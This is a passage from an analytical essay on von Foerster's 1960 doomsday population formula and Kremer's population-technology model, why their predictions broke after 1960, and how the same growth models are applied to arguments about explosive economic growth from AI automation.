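If Tasmania had 800 potential learners, the same fraction of the Old World's population in 1500 would be 80 million. If ideas rise in proportion to people, the larger group has 100,000 times as many. In Henrich's equation, the term that improves skills depends on N only through its logarithm, so it is 2.6 times as large for the larger group. Tasmania falls behind the Old World under both rules, but only the proportional one leads to Kremer's hyperbola. The case for a ψ near one therefore still depends on the shape of the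 world population curve, including the centuries for which the figures are least reliable.

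## Why the pattern broke after about 1960

The evidence for a strong effect of population comes mainly from the shape of the world population curve, which changed soon after von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their formula to it. The table compares the 1960 formula with later population figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
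| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | +13% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | +12% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | +6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | −11% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | −71% |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | −87% |

For thirty years the formula's figures were too low. Umpleby lists a 1975 note in *Science* by James Serrin, "Is Doomsday on Target?". That year the world had about 4.0 billion people, 11% more than the formula gives. When Umpleby declared population "still ahead of schedule" in 1987, it was 7% above the formula's figure.

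The formula's growth rates were wrong before its figures overtook the actual population in the 1990s, which is the date Shendruk (2026) gives for its failure in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula implied 1.6%, and by 1.8% in the 1980s, when the formula implied 2.4%. From 1990 to 2020 it grew by 1.3% a year, while the formula implied 5.5%. Because the actual population was above the formula's figure in 1970, it took about two decades for the slowdown to bring it below that figure. The formula therefore came closest to the true population when its growth rate was already badly wrong.

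The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, which implies average growth of only 0.4% a year until then. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run. The large number of young people accounts for 79% of the increase expected by 2054. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier.

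The United Nations still listed this edition as its latest in September 2026, but its projections may already be too high. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect population to peak in 2056, according to an account of their August 2026 paper in Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). They estimate that the peak will be 9 billion people and that fertility in 2026 is about 2.2 or lower, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026).

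### 13 November 2026

About 8.3 billion people were alive a month before the singularity date, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The formula gives about two trillion for the same day.

The exact date was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), a *Newsweek* article, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The formula's central estimate, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but its margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the data could not have determined even the year.

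The paper also had a serious purpose, though readers have never agreed on what it was. The historian Alan MacEachern draws on von Foerster's archive in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). Von Foerster became a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. In MacEachern's reading, von Foerster thought that people could keep escaping famine and disease by cooperating, and would therefore have to limit their numbers deliberately.

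Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population at a chosen level. They calculated that it would require halving the birth rate, or reducing the average family to slightly more than two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and listed measures including legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. The birth rate has since roughly halved, as Shendruk notes, and fertility has fallen to 2.3 children per woman, so the world has come close to both targets. Some governments restricted births, most famously China's, but no mechanism controlled the world's population as a whole.

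Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, although the paper does discuss lower fertility as a policy. A woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, saw the possibility more clearly. In November 1960, she wrote to von Foerster that women there had no real choice about family size, because birth control was unreliable and they had no legal way to end an unwanted pregnancy. She argued that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon resolve itself. MacEachern reports that von Foerster agreed wholeheartedly.

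In 2026 *Science* published "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", a piece on the formula by the economist Javier Birchenall. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall covers the model's originality and early successes as well as its eventual failure. Rocha, who discussed von Foerster's original paper with him, objects that it was never a sincere forecast. He thinks its purpose was to show that nobody can extrapolate a system that adapts, and to urge people to act before resources ran short.

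That fits the paper's closing pages, but the paper also says the date can be predicted to within about ten years. Whatever the intent, its equation, unlike Kremer's full model, contains nothing that would make growth slow down.

### How technology outruns population

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts at once to better technology, so income per person never rises. This is a reasonable approximation when technology improves slowly, but births and deaths can change a population only so fast. Kremer therefore replaces instant adjustment with a growth rate n(y) that depends on income per person, y. Since income is A·P^(−ℓ), it grows at the rate

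(dy/dt)/y = a − ℓ·n(y)

where a is the growth rate of technology. Income stays constant only if population grows at a/ℓ.

Population grows only if income is above w, the level at which births equal deaths, and faster growth requires higher income. As population rises, technology improves faster, so the income needed for population to keep up with technology also rises.

The speed of adjustment determines how far income must rise. Suppose that half of any gap between income and w closes in a century, which is slightly faster than Bouscasse and colleagues found for England before the Industrial Revolution. If technology improved at a steady rate, income would settle where

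ln(y/w) = a × 100 / ln 2

The table shows the result for three rates of progress, at a land share of a third.

| Technical progress per year | Population growth needed to keep up | Income compared with w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.033% | 0.1% | 5% higher |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | A third higher |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | About double |

In the model, income therefore stays nearly flat for thousands of years and then begins to rise, although only the number of people has changed.

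The calculation behind the table assumes that population growth always rises with income. Kremer instead assumes a hump-shaped curve. Population shrinks at very low incomes because so many people die. Growth is zero at income w, rises with income up to a level he calls y*, and then falls as families have fewer children. He bases this shape on surveys showing that population growth rose with income for most of history, but that fertility has recently fallen as incomes rose. Economists attribute the fall in fertility to the rising value of parents' time, especially women's, to the greater benefit of educating a few children well, and to changes in how much children and parents support each other.

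Population growth can offset only a limited amount of technical progress because it has a maximum rate. World population growth peaked at about 2.2% a year. With a land share of a third, that offsets at most 0.73% a year of technical progress. If technology improves by 2% a year, income per person rises by about 1.3% a year even when population growth is at its peak. Once income passes y*, the level at which population growth peaks, population growth declines and income rises faster. At population growth of 1%, income grows by 1.7% a year.

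### The phase diagram

Kremer uses a phase diagram to show that an economy cannot avoid this path by starting with a different population or income. The diagram has population on the horizontal axis and income on the vertical axis, and it shows which way the economy moves from every combination of the two.

A horizontal line at income w marks where population is constant. Population grows above the line and shrinks below it. A separate curve marks the combinations of population and income at which income is constant, because population is growing just fast enough to offset technical progress. Income rises to the right of the curve, where more people make progress faster, and falls to the left. The curve lies above the line wherever there are any people, because at w technology is improving while population is constant.

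An economy with few people and a high income starts to the left of the curve. Its population grows quickly and its income falls until it crosses the curve. An economy poorer than w loses people until its income recovers and it crosses the line. Both end up above the line and to the right of the curve, where population and income rise together, and no path leads out of that region.

Income in that region must eventually pass y*. It can settle only where population growth is zero, because a growing population would improve technology fast enough to raise income again. The only such income above w lies beyond the top of the hump. The proof requires the scale effect B to be positive, so the condition that makes population growth accelerate also guarantees that the acceleration will end.

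Factors other than income also affected population growth. Gibbs recounts that after the Second World War, death rates fell rapidly in many countries thanks to medicine, sanitation and better food supplies, while birth rates stayed high. Better medicine increases population growth at a given income, which raises the whole hump. This may be why growth was well above Kremer's fitted line in the 1950s and 1960s, just before falling below it.

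### Why income growth levelled off too

The hump explains why population growth fell, but not why technical progress stopped accelerating. In the simple model, technology's growth rate is proportional to population, which rose 2.7-fold between 1960 and 2024. If technology grew by 2% a year in 1960, it should have grown by more than 5% in 2024. Instead, income per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate of about 1.7% a year for well over a century.

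The usual explanation is that φ is below 1, so technology settles at a growth rate of ψ·n/(1−φ), however large the population is. Subtracting ℓ·n for the pressure on land gives the growth rate of income per person:

n·(ψ − ℓ(1−φ))/(1−φ) = n·B/(1−φ)

The scale effect B appears here as well, so the same quantity that made population growth accelerate in the Malthusian era also determines whether a growing population makes people richer today. With Kremer's values (n = 1%, B = 1 and φ = 2/5), income grows by 1.7% a year. The match with the American figure does not test the theory, because Kremer obtained φ by assuming that technology grows by 2% a year.

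When φ is below 1, Kremer expects technical progress to keep speeding up for some time after population growth peaks, because earlier population growth still affects it. He also doesn't rule out φ = 1, because steady productivity growth since the war might reflect temporary factors, problems in measuring technology, or a shortage of something other than ideas.

Steady growth also depended on a rising share of workers going into research, which made the number of researchers grow much faster than the population. Under the American estimate of φ = −2.1, with ψ = 1, the number of researchers would have to grow by 3.1% a year for technology to improve by 1% a year. If the workforce grew by 1% a year, the share of workers in research would have to double every 33 years. Starting from one worker in a hundred, everyone would be a researcher after about 220 years. On these figures, the steady American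 growth rate is not permanent, because the share of workers in research must eventually stop rising.

### Can a theory that allows both be tested?

The rule that the population growth rate rises in proportion to population has failed as a forecast. At the 2024 population, Kremer's fitted line gives growth of 4.3% a year, almost five times the actual rate. World output has also fallen below Roodman's hyperbola. When Kremer wrote, the statistical evidence for a break was mixed. His unweighted regression showed signs of a break in 1970, but the weighted version showed little.

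This failure doesn't refute Kremer's full theory, in which the rule is only an approximation that holds while population adjusts quickly compared with technical progress. But the theory can't be credited with predicting what happened, because Kremer published it thirty years after population growth had peaked and took the falling side of the hump from evidence on modern fertility. Without that assumption, his model still implies that growth can't accelerate forever, since there is a limit to how fast people can have children, but growth would have levelled off at its maximum instead of halving.

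The theory doesn't give a date for the break either, because it doesn't determine the maximum rate of population growth. On Kremer's line, growth would reach a maximum of 2.2% at 4.2 billion people, which the world passed in the late 1970s, about 15 years after the actual peak. With a maximum of 3%, the break would have come at 5.7 billion, in the mid-1990s.

The theory makes a testable claim about how growth would slow. If population had simply run into a Malthusian limit, incomes would have fallen and deaths risen. Instead, incomes rose, and global life expectancy reached 73.3 years in 2024, 8.4 years more than in 1995, according to the United Nations. This is good evidence that the slowdown was not simply the result of a Malthusian limit. It is much weaker evidence that people produce ideas, because technical progress from any source would have raised incomes and reduced fertility once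 it outpaced population growth.

The idea that fertility falls once income passes a certain level fits recent evidence less well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent decline has increasingly come from low- and middle-income countries and from poorer, less educated people, as 红星新闻 reports. They think the richest countries may end up with the highest fertility, though still below replacement. Income alone would not produce this pattern. Schooling, contraception and changing expectations could all have lowered fertility in countries that are still poor. As the letter from Wolfville illustrates, people may also not have the number of children they want.

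A stricter test is to require the same values of ψ, φ and ℓ to fit both periods. Let R be the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of technology in the modern era. In steady growth R equals (1−φ)/ψ, so the scale effect for the earlier era becomes

B = ψ·(1 − ℓ·R)

| Source of R | R | B at ℓ = 1/3 | B at ℓ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer, using population growth | 0.5 | 0.83ψ | 0.95ψ |
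| American research data | 3.1 | −0.03ψ | 0.69ψ |

Kremer gets a low R because he measures research effort by population, which grew more slowly than the number of researchers. With the American figure and a land share of a third, no positive value of ψ makes population growth accelerate, so the theory would contradict the long-run record it was designed to explain. With a land share of a tenth, the two periods are compatible. Better evidence on how much of a farming society's output depended on land could therefore strongly support or undermine the theory, provided research was as hard for early farmers as it is for modern researchers. That condition is difficult to check, and a defender could argue that φ has changed. Each such adjustment makes the theory harder to refute and reduces the support it gets from fitting the data.

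The coming fall in population will be another test. Suppose technology is growing by 2% a year when research effort stops increasing. If φ is 1, technology will keep growing at 2%. With Kremer's φ of 2/5, its growth rate will fall to 1.25% after 50 years and 0.9% after a century. If research effort instead shrinks by 0.5% a year, then with Kremer's φ and his ψ of 6/5, technology will never exceed about six times its starting level.

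Kremer generally assumed that population growth would not stay below zero at high incomes, but noted that if it did, population would eventually approach zero whatever the value of φ. Fertility is now below replacement in most countries, which makes this case much more relevant than it seemed in 1993. Steady productivity growth over several decades of flat or declining research effort would be strong evidence against the claim that φ is below 1. A few years of data won't be enough, because productivity growth varies too much from one decade to the next.

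## Why the same models are cited for explosive growth from AI

The prediction that technical progress will slow as populations shrink depends on researchers being people. In the past, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback ended when richer people stopped having more children. Machines that do research could restore it, because higher output can buy more of them.

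In 2020, Roodman named AI as the most plausible cause of a new economic explosion, and in 2021 Davidson set out the argument at length. To show how AI could restore the loop, Davidson imagines a company announcing robots that can do any job for less than a human worker costs. Investors could then use output to expand the workforce, as they now use it to build more factories.

### The condition for acceleration

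Replacing people with machines in Kremer's model gives three equations:

Y = A·K^(1−ℓ)

dK/dt = s·Y

dA/dt = g·K^ψ·A^φ

K is the number of machines, which do all the work in farms, factories and laboratories, and s is the share of output that goes into building more of them. As before, ℓ is the land share. For simplicity, machines never wear out in this model.

Let m be the growth rate of machines and a the growth rate of technology. Dividing the second equation by K and the third by A gives

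m = s·A·K^(−ℓ)

a = g·K^ψ·A^(φ−1)

Better technology speeds up the building of machines, and more machines speed up research. Two things work against this. Each extra machine adds less to output because land is fixed, and if φ is below 1, existing technology makes each further percentage gain harder. As a result, m rises only when a is greater than ℓ·m, and a rises only when ψ·m is greater than (1−φ)·a. Both can happen together only if

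ψ > ℓ(1−φ)

This is exactly the condition for population growth to accelerate in Kremer's general model. When it holds, the ratio of a to m settles at a level where both keep rising, and growth becomes hyperbolic. The scale effect for machines is

(ψ − ℓ(1−φ)) / (2−φ)

The numerator is the scale effect for population, and dividing it by 2−φ makes it smaller when φ is below 1. This is because building machines takes time and output, whereas population adjusts at once in Kremer's simple model.

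The table applies the formula to values from earlier sections. The last two columns give the time to the singularity if the number of machines is growing by 5% or 30% a year and the ratio of a to m has already settled.

| Values | Scale effect, population | Scale effect, machines | Years left at 5% | Years left at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's ψ and φ, ℓ = 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 32 | 5 |
| American research data, ℓ = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 119 | 20 |
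| American research data, ℓ = 1/3 | −0.03 | −0.01 | Never | Never |

Meeting the condition therefore doesn't mean an explosion is imminent. With the American data and a land share of a tenth, an automated economy whose stock of machines grew by 5% a year would take more than a century to explode.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives an equivalent condition and tests it with the same American estimate, in which (1−φ)/ψ is about 3.1. Growth then accelerates if fixed inputs have a weight below 1/3.1, or 0.32. Kremer and Roodman both use a weight of about 0.1, well below this limit, in versions of their models with capital. However, the equations assume that the weight never changes. If machines became abundant while energy or minerals stayed scarce, the scarce inputs could matter much more than they do today.

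### How fast machines could multiply at first

Growth in an automated economy also depends on what an artificial worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this cost with technology held constant, so that none of the growth comes from new ideas. They assume the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, the hardware to match that cost about $15,000 per worker. If software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, and people invested at least 20% of output, a normal share for a Western country, output could grow by 30% a year.

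The result is very sensitive to the estimate of how many operations the brain performs. If the true number is ten times higher, people would have to invest all their output to reach 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years, so falling prices would offset a tenfold difference in about eight years. They leave out the cost of robot bodies and note that heavy demand could raise the price of chips.

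Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss whether limited demand could hold back growth. When population doubles, output can double because twice as many people buy the same things. Adding AI workers raises output without adding human consumers, so each person would have to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu think this makes explosive growth harder if AI can't speed up research, because people would need better products as well as more of them. But they point out that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology.

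### Automating production or research alone

Machines might take over production long before they take over research, or the other way round. Trammell and Korinek, who review economic models of full automation, conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not be enough to cause it alone.

In the equations above, if machines do all the production while human researchers keep technology growing at a rate a of 1% a year, output growth settles at a/ℓ, where ℓ is the land share. The same formula gives population growth under the Malthusian limit. Output grows 10% a year if the land share is a tenth, and 3% if it is a third.

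Suppose machines do all the research while a constant number of people produce everything else. If we ignore capital in production, output and the amount people can spend on research rise only in proportion to technology. Growth then accelerates only if ψ is greater than 1−φ. In the American data, 1−φ is about three times as large as ψ, so growth would slow.

The economy-wide estimate may be a poor guide to research on AI itself. Ord examines a loop that needs no new hardware. The amount of research that AI can do is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. Putting C·A in place of the number of researchers gives

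dA/dt = g·C^ψ·A^(ψ+φ)

With C constant, growth is hyperbolic if ψ is greater than 1−φ, a much stricter condition than for a fully automated economy. Doubling the efficiency of software only doubles the research workforce, whereas doubling technology in Kremer's model of a farming economy supports eight times as many people. The software loop therefore accelerates only if ideas get harder to find much more slowly in software than in the American economy as a whole.

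*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through a case in which software progress accelerates, with a scale effect of 0.39. Software has to become about 370 times as efficient before its growth rate rises tenfold. Nine doublings are enough for that, and they take less than four times as long as the first doubling alone, because each takes only 76% as long as the one before.

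Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. It puts the chance at about 65% for a loop in which AI also designs better chips, and 80% for one in which AI helps to produce more of them. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because building more chips increases the research workforce without requiring new ideas.

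Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth on their own may do so together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

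These models mostly treat better AI as cheaper AI, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) identifies as a weakness. Running twice as many copies of a system may not help with a research task that the system can't do. Ord considers the simplification cautious, since real AI research could also make systems more intelligent. He is right if the first systems can already do every essential research task, but otherwise the equation assumes an ability they lack.

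Copies may also be less useful for research than for production. Erdil and Besiroglu count copying as an advantage, because firms could pick the best-performing system and run it everywhere. But Simon worried that people who think alike would repeat one another's discoveries, and copies of one program may think more alike than any group of people. Such repetition would lower ψ, which appears in every version of the condition.

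### Tasks that machines can't do

Machines may also never do every task. Davidson discusses a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which tasks that are essential but hard to improve hold back growth. If robots harvested unlimited wheat but only people could bake, the supply of bread would depend on the number of bakers.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays limited even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

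The gains from automating part of the economy can then be small. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if machines did all the work of the American software industry at unlimited speed, output would rise by only about 2% at σ = 0.5. The industry accounts for about 2% of output. If machines did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by 18% at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer.

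This calculation keeps the workers and equipment in all other tasks unchanged. If everyone whose job disappeared could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the gain would be about 78%. Erdil and Besiroglu do allow people and equipment to move. In their model, if people still do a fraction f of tasks and machines do the rest without limit, output is multiplied by

f^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives the increase for different values of f and σ.

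| Share of tasks people still do | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 3.9-fold |
| A quarter | 7-fold | 16-fold | 100-fold |
| A tenth | 27-fold | 100-fold | 2,200-fold |
| A twentieth | 72-fold | 400-fold | 22,000-fold |

Most of the gain comes late in automation. At σ = 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks raises output fourfold. Reducing the share that people do from a half to a tenth raises it another 25-fold. A few hard-to-automate tasks can therefore hold output far below what full automation would allow, but output can still increase enormously.

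The growth rate depends on how long that increase takes as well as on its size. A 100-fold rise in output takes about 18 years at 30% growth a year and about 80 years at 6%. The table also assumes unlimited machine labour, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

The two papers also disagree about σ. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a study that puts the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States at 0.45 to 0.87. But Jones and Tonetti explain that this differs from the elasticity between tasks. A bakery that buys a kneading machine has replaced labour with capital, but kneading still can't substitute for baking. Estimates for capital and labour may therefore make tasks look more interchangeable than they are.

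### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on how automation has worked so far. By their account, it helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

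They then let automation speed up research, which makes more automation worthwhile. For ψ and φ they use 1 and −2, also based on the American research data. If machines keep improving as they have in the business sector as a whole, growth rises from 2.0% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060. Even in that case, the explosion comes only when machines take over the last tasks.

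The historical estimates are less certain than this precision suggests. No official statistics record which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". By their main estimate, machines in the business sector improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the rate in the slow one.

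Davidson and colleagues also consider bottlenecks but get an explosion within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent one if machines take over new tasks fast enough. Their simulation is based on recent trends in AI, while Jones and Tonetti's is based on decades of automation by tractors, industrial robots and computers. Engineers had to design most of those machines for particular tasks. A general system would depart from that pattern if it could learn new tasks by itself, but not if it needed years of adaptation for each trade.

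Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains to come late because growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of essential tasks. His example is that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This is an argument about timing, since machines might learn to make these decisions too.

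Forecasts for the near future are much lower than explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply in which Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7 points. Even the higher figure would leave growth far below 30%, but both estimates cover only a decade, so they provide little evidence about an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

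### Experiments, energy and regulation

Adding researchers can't speed up some research. A clinical trial takes as long as the disease takes to respond, and extra physicists may have to wait for the same accelerator. These delays would make ψ smaller in the research equation. If ψ were half as large and φ unchanged, growth would accelerate only if fixed inputs had a weight below 0.16, instead of 0.32.

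Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years between paying for AI workers and having them available reduce growth only slightly. That is a good answer to doubts about how quickly firms can build data centres, but it doesn't address slow experiments, which aren't limited by the number of workers. Davidson lists physical experiments as a possible bottleneck, along with mining, transport and the time people need to adjust. He gives less than a 50% chance that any bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, and says he has spent very little time on the question.

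Natural limits would eventually stop growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. If output needed energy and built-up land in fixed proportion, land would run out first, after a roughly 70-fold increase in output. Growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in 16 years. So these limits allow a short period of explosive growth, but a long one would require using land and energy much more efficiently.

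These limits are set by how much exists, but shortages could hold back output much earlier if mines, power stations and factories took a long time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, occasionally reaching about 15%. They think AI could help double that. But China was mostly adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which is easier than building industries nobody has built.

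Governments could also choose to prevent explosive growth. Large computing centres are hard to hide, and laws could require human supervision in hospitals or courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt such rules would hold for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be very large and the cost of training AI keeps falling. They compare the problem to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

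Their historical example is Britain, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got around the bans from the 1780s, and Britain had repealed them by the 1840s. But Britain meant the bans to keep rivals from copying a technology it was using as fast as it could, so they are weak evidence about whether countries could agree to limit a technology they all feared.

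People may also want other people to do some jobs, even if machines do them better. Chess fans still pay to watch human champions, although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu think such preferences cover 5% to 10% of current tasks, which would still leave room for a very large increase in output. Unreliable AI would have a similar effect, because people would still do part of any task that needed their supervision.

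Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The chance that at least one of them does can still be substantial, though it is smaller than if the obstacles were independent, because AI that could overcome one would probably help with others. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all tasks. Davidson's estimate for his robot example is more than one in three, and neither estimate was calculated from a model.

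### What the argument takes from history

The derivation for machines needs the research equation, a land share, and machines that can do all the work. It takes ψ and φ from American data since 1930 and uses no ancient population figures. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore say that the argument would still persuade them if the theory explained economic history poorly.

Because of this independence, a farming era without any acceleration would be compatible with explosive growth from AI. With ψ = 1, φ = −2 and a land share of a third, the theory implies steady growth among farmers. With the same ψ and φ but a land share of a tenth, which might be reasonable for an industrial economy, the condition for acceleration holds. Conversely, even if population did follow a perfect hyperbola until 1960, machines could fail to repeat it because they couldn't do some essential task or because they depended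 on scarce minerals.

History matters more for the claim that growth stopped accelerating because of population. If growth levelled off because higher output no longer led to more people, closing that loop again should restart the acceleration. More researchers of any kind would help less if the cause was that ideas became much harder to find. Davidson thinks the broken loop was the main reason. In the models he reviewed, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had continued to rise with output, even allowing for how hard research had become. That conclusion also depends on the land share, since it fails when the models use the American research data and a land share of a third.

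The long-run record also provides a precedent for growth rising to rates never seen before. Critics object that growth of 30% a year is far outside all experience. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3% in 1400 was also higher than anything earlier, as was 3% in 1900. This reply works equally well whether growth accelerated continuously or in a few jumps. But the rise from 0.3% to 3% took about 500 years, so the precedent is for large increases in growth, not sudden ones.

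Economists who forecast growth have mostly relied on the recent past. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey gave them growth rates for the twentieth century only and didn't mention AI that could replace workers, so their answers are better evidence of what they expected from existing trends than of what they would expect from full automation.

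Davidson gives more weight to a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, which searched economic statistics for signs that growth was about to take off and found none. Davidson accepts this as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years, but not over longer periods. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, even 20 years of such statistics wouldn't be enough to rule out a later explosion, because growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them.

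Growth statistics are therefore a poor early guide to whether the loop is closing. Measuring what AI can do is more informative. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does this with data on time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that AI can complete. For the argument from growth models, the last research tasks that still need people matter most. An average over many tasks could improve for years without showing how hard those tasks are.
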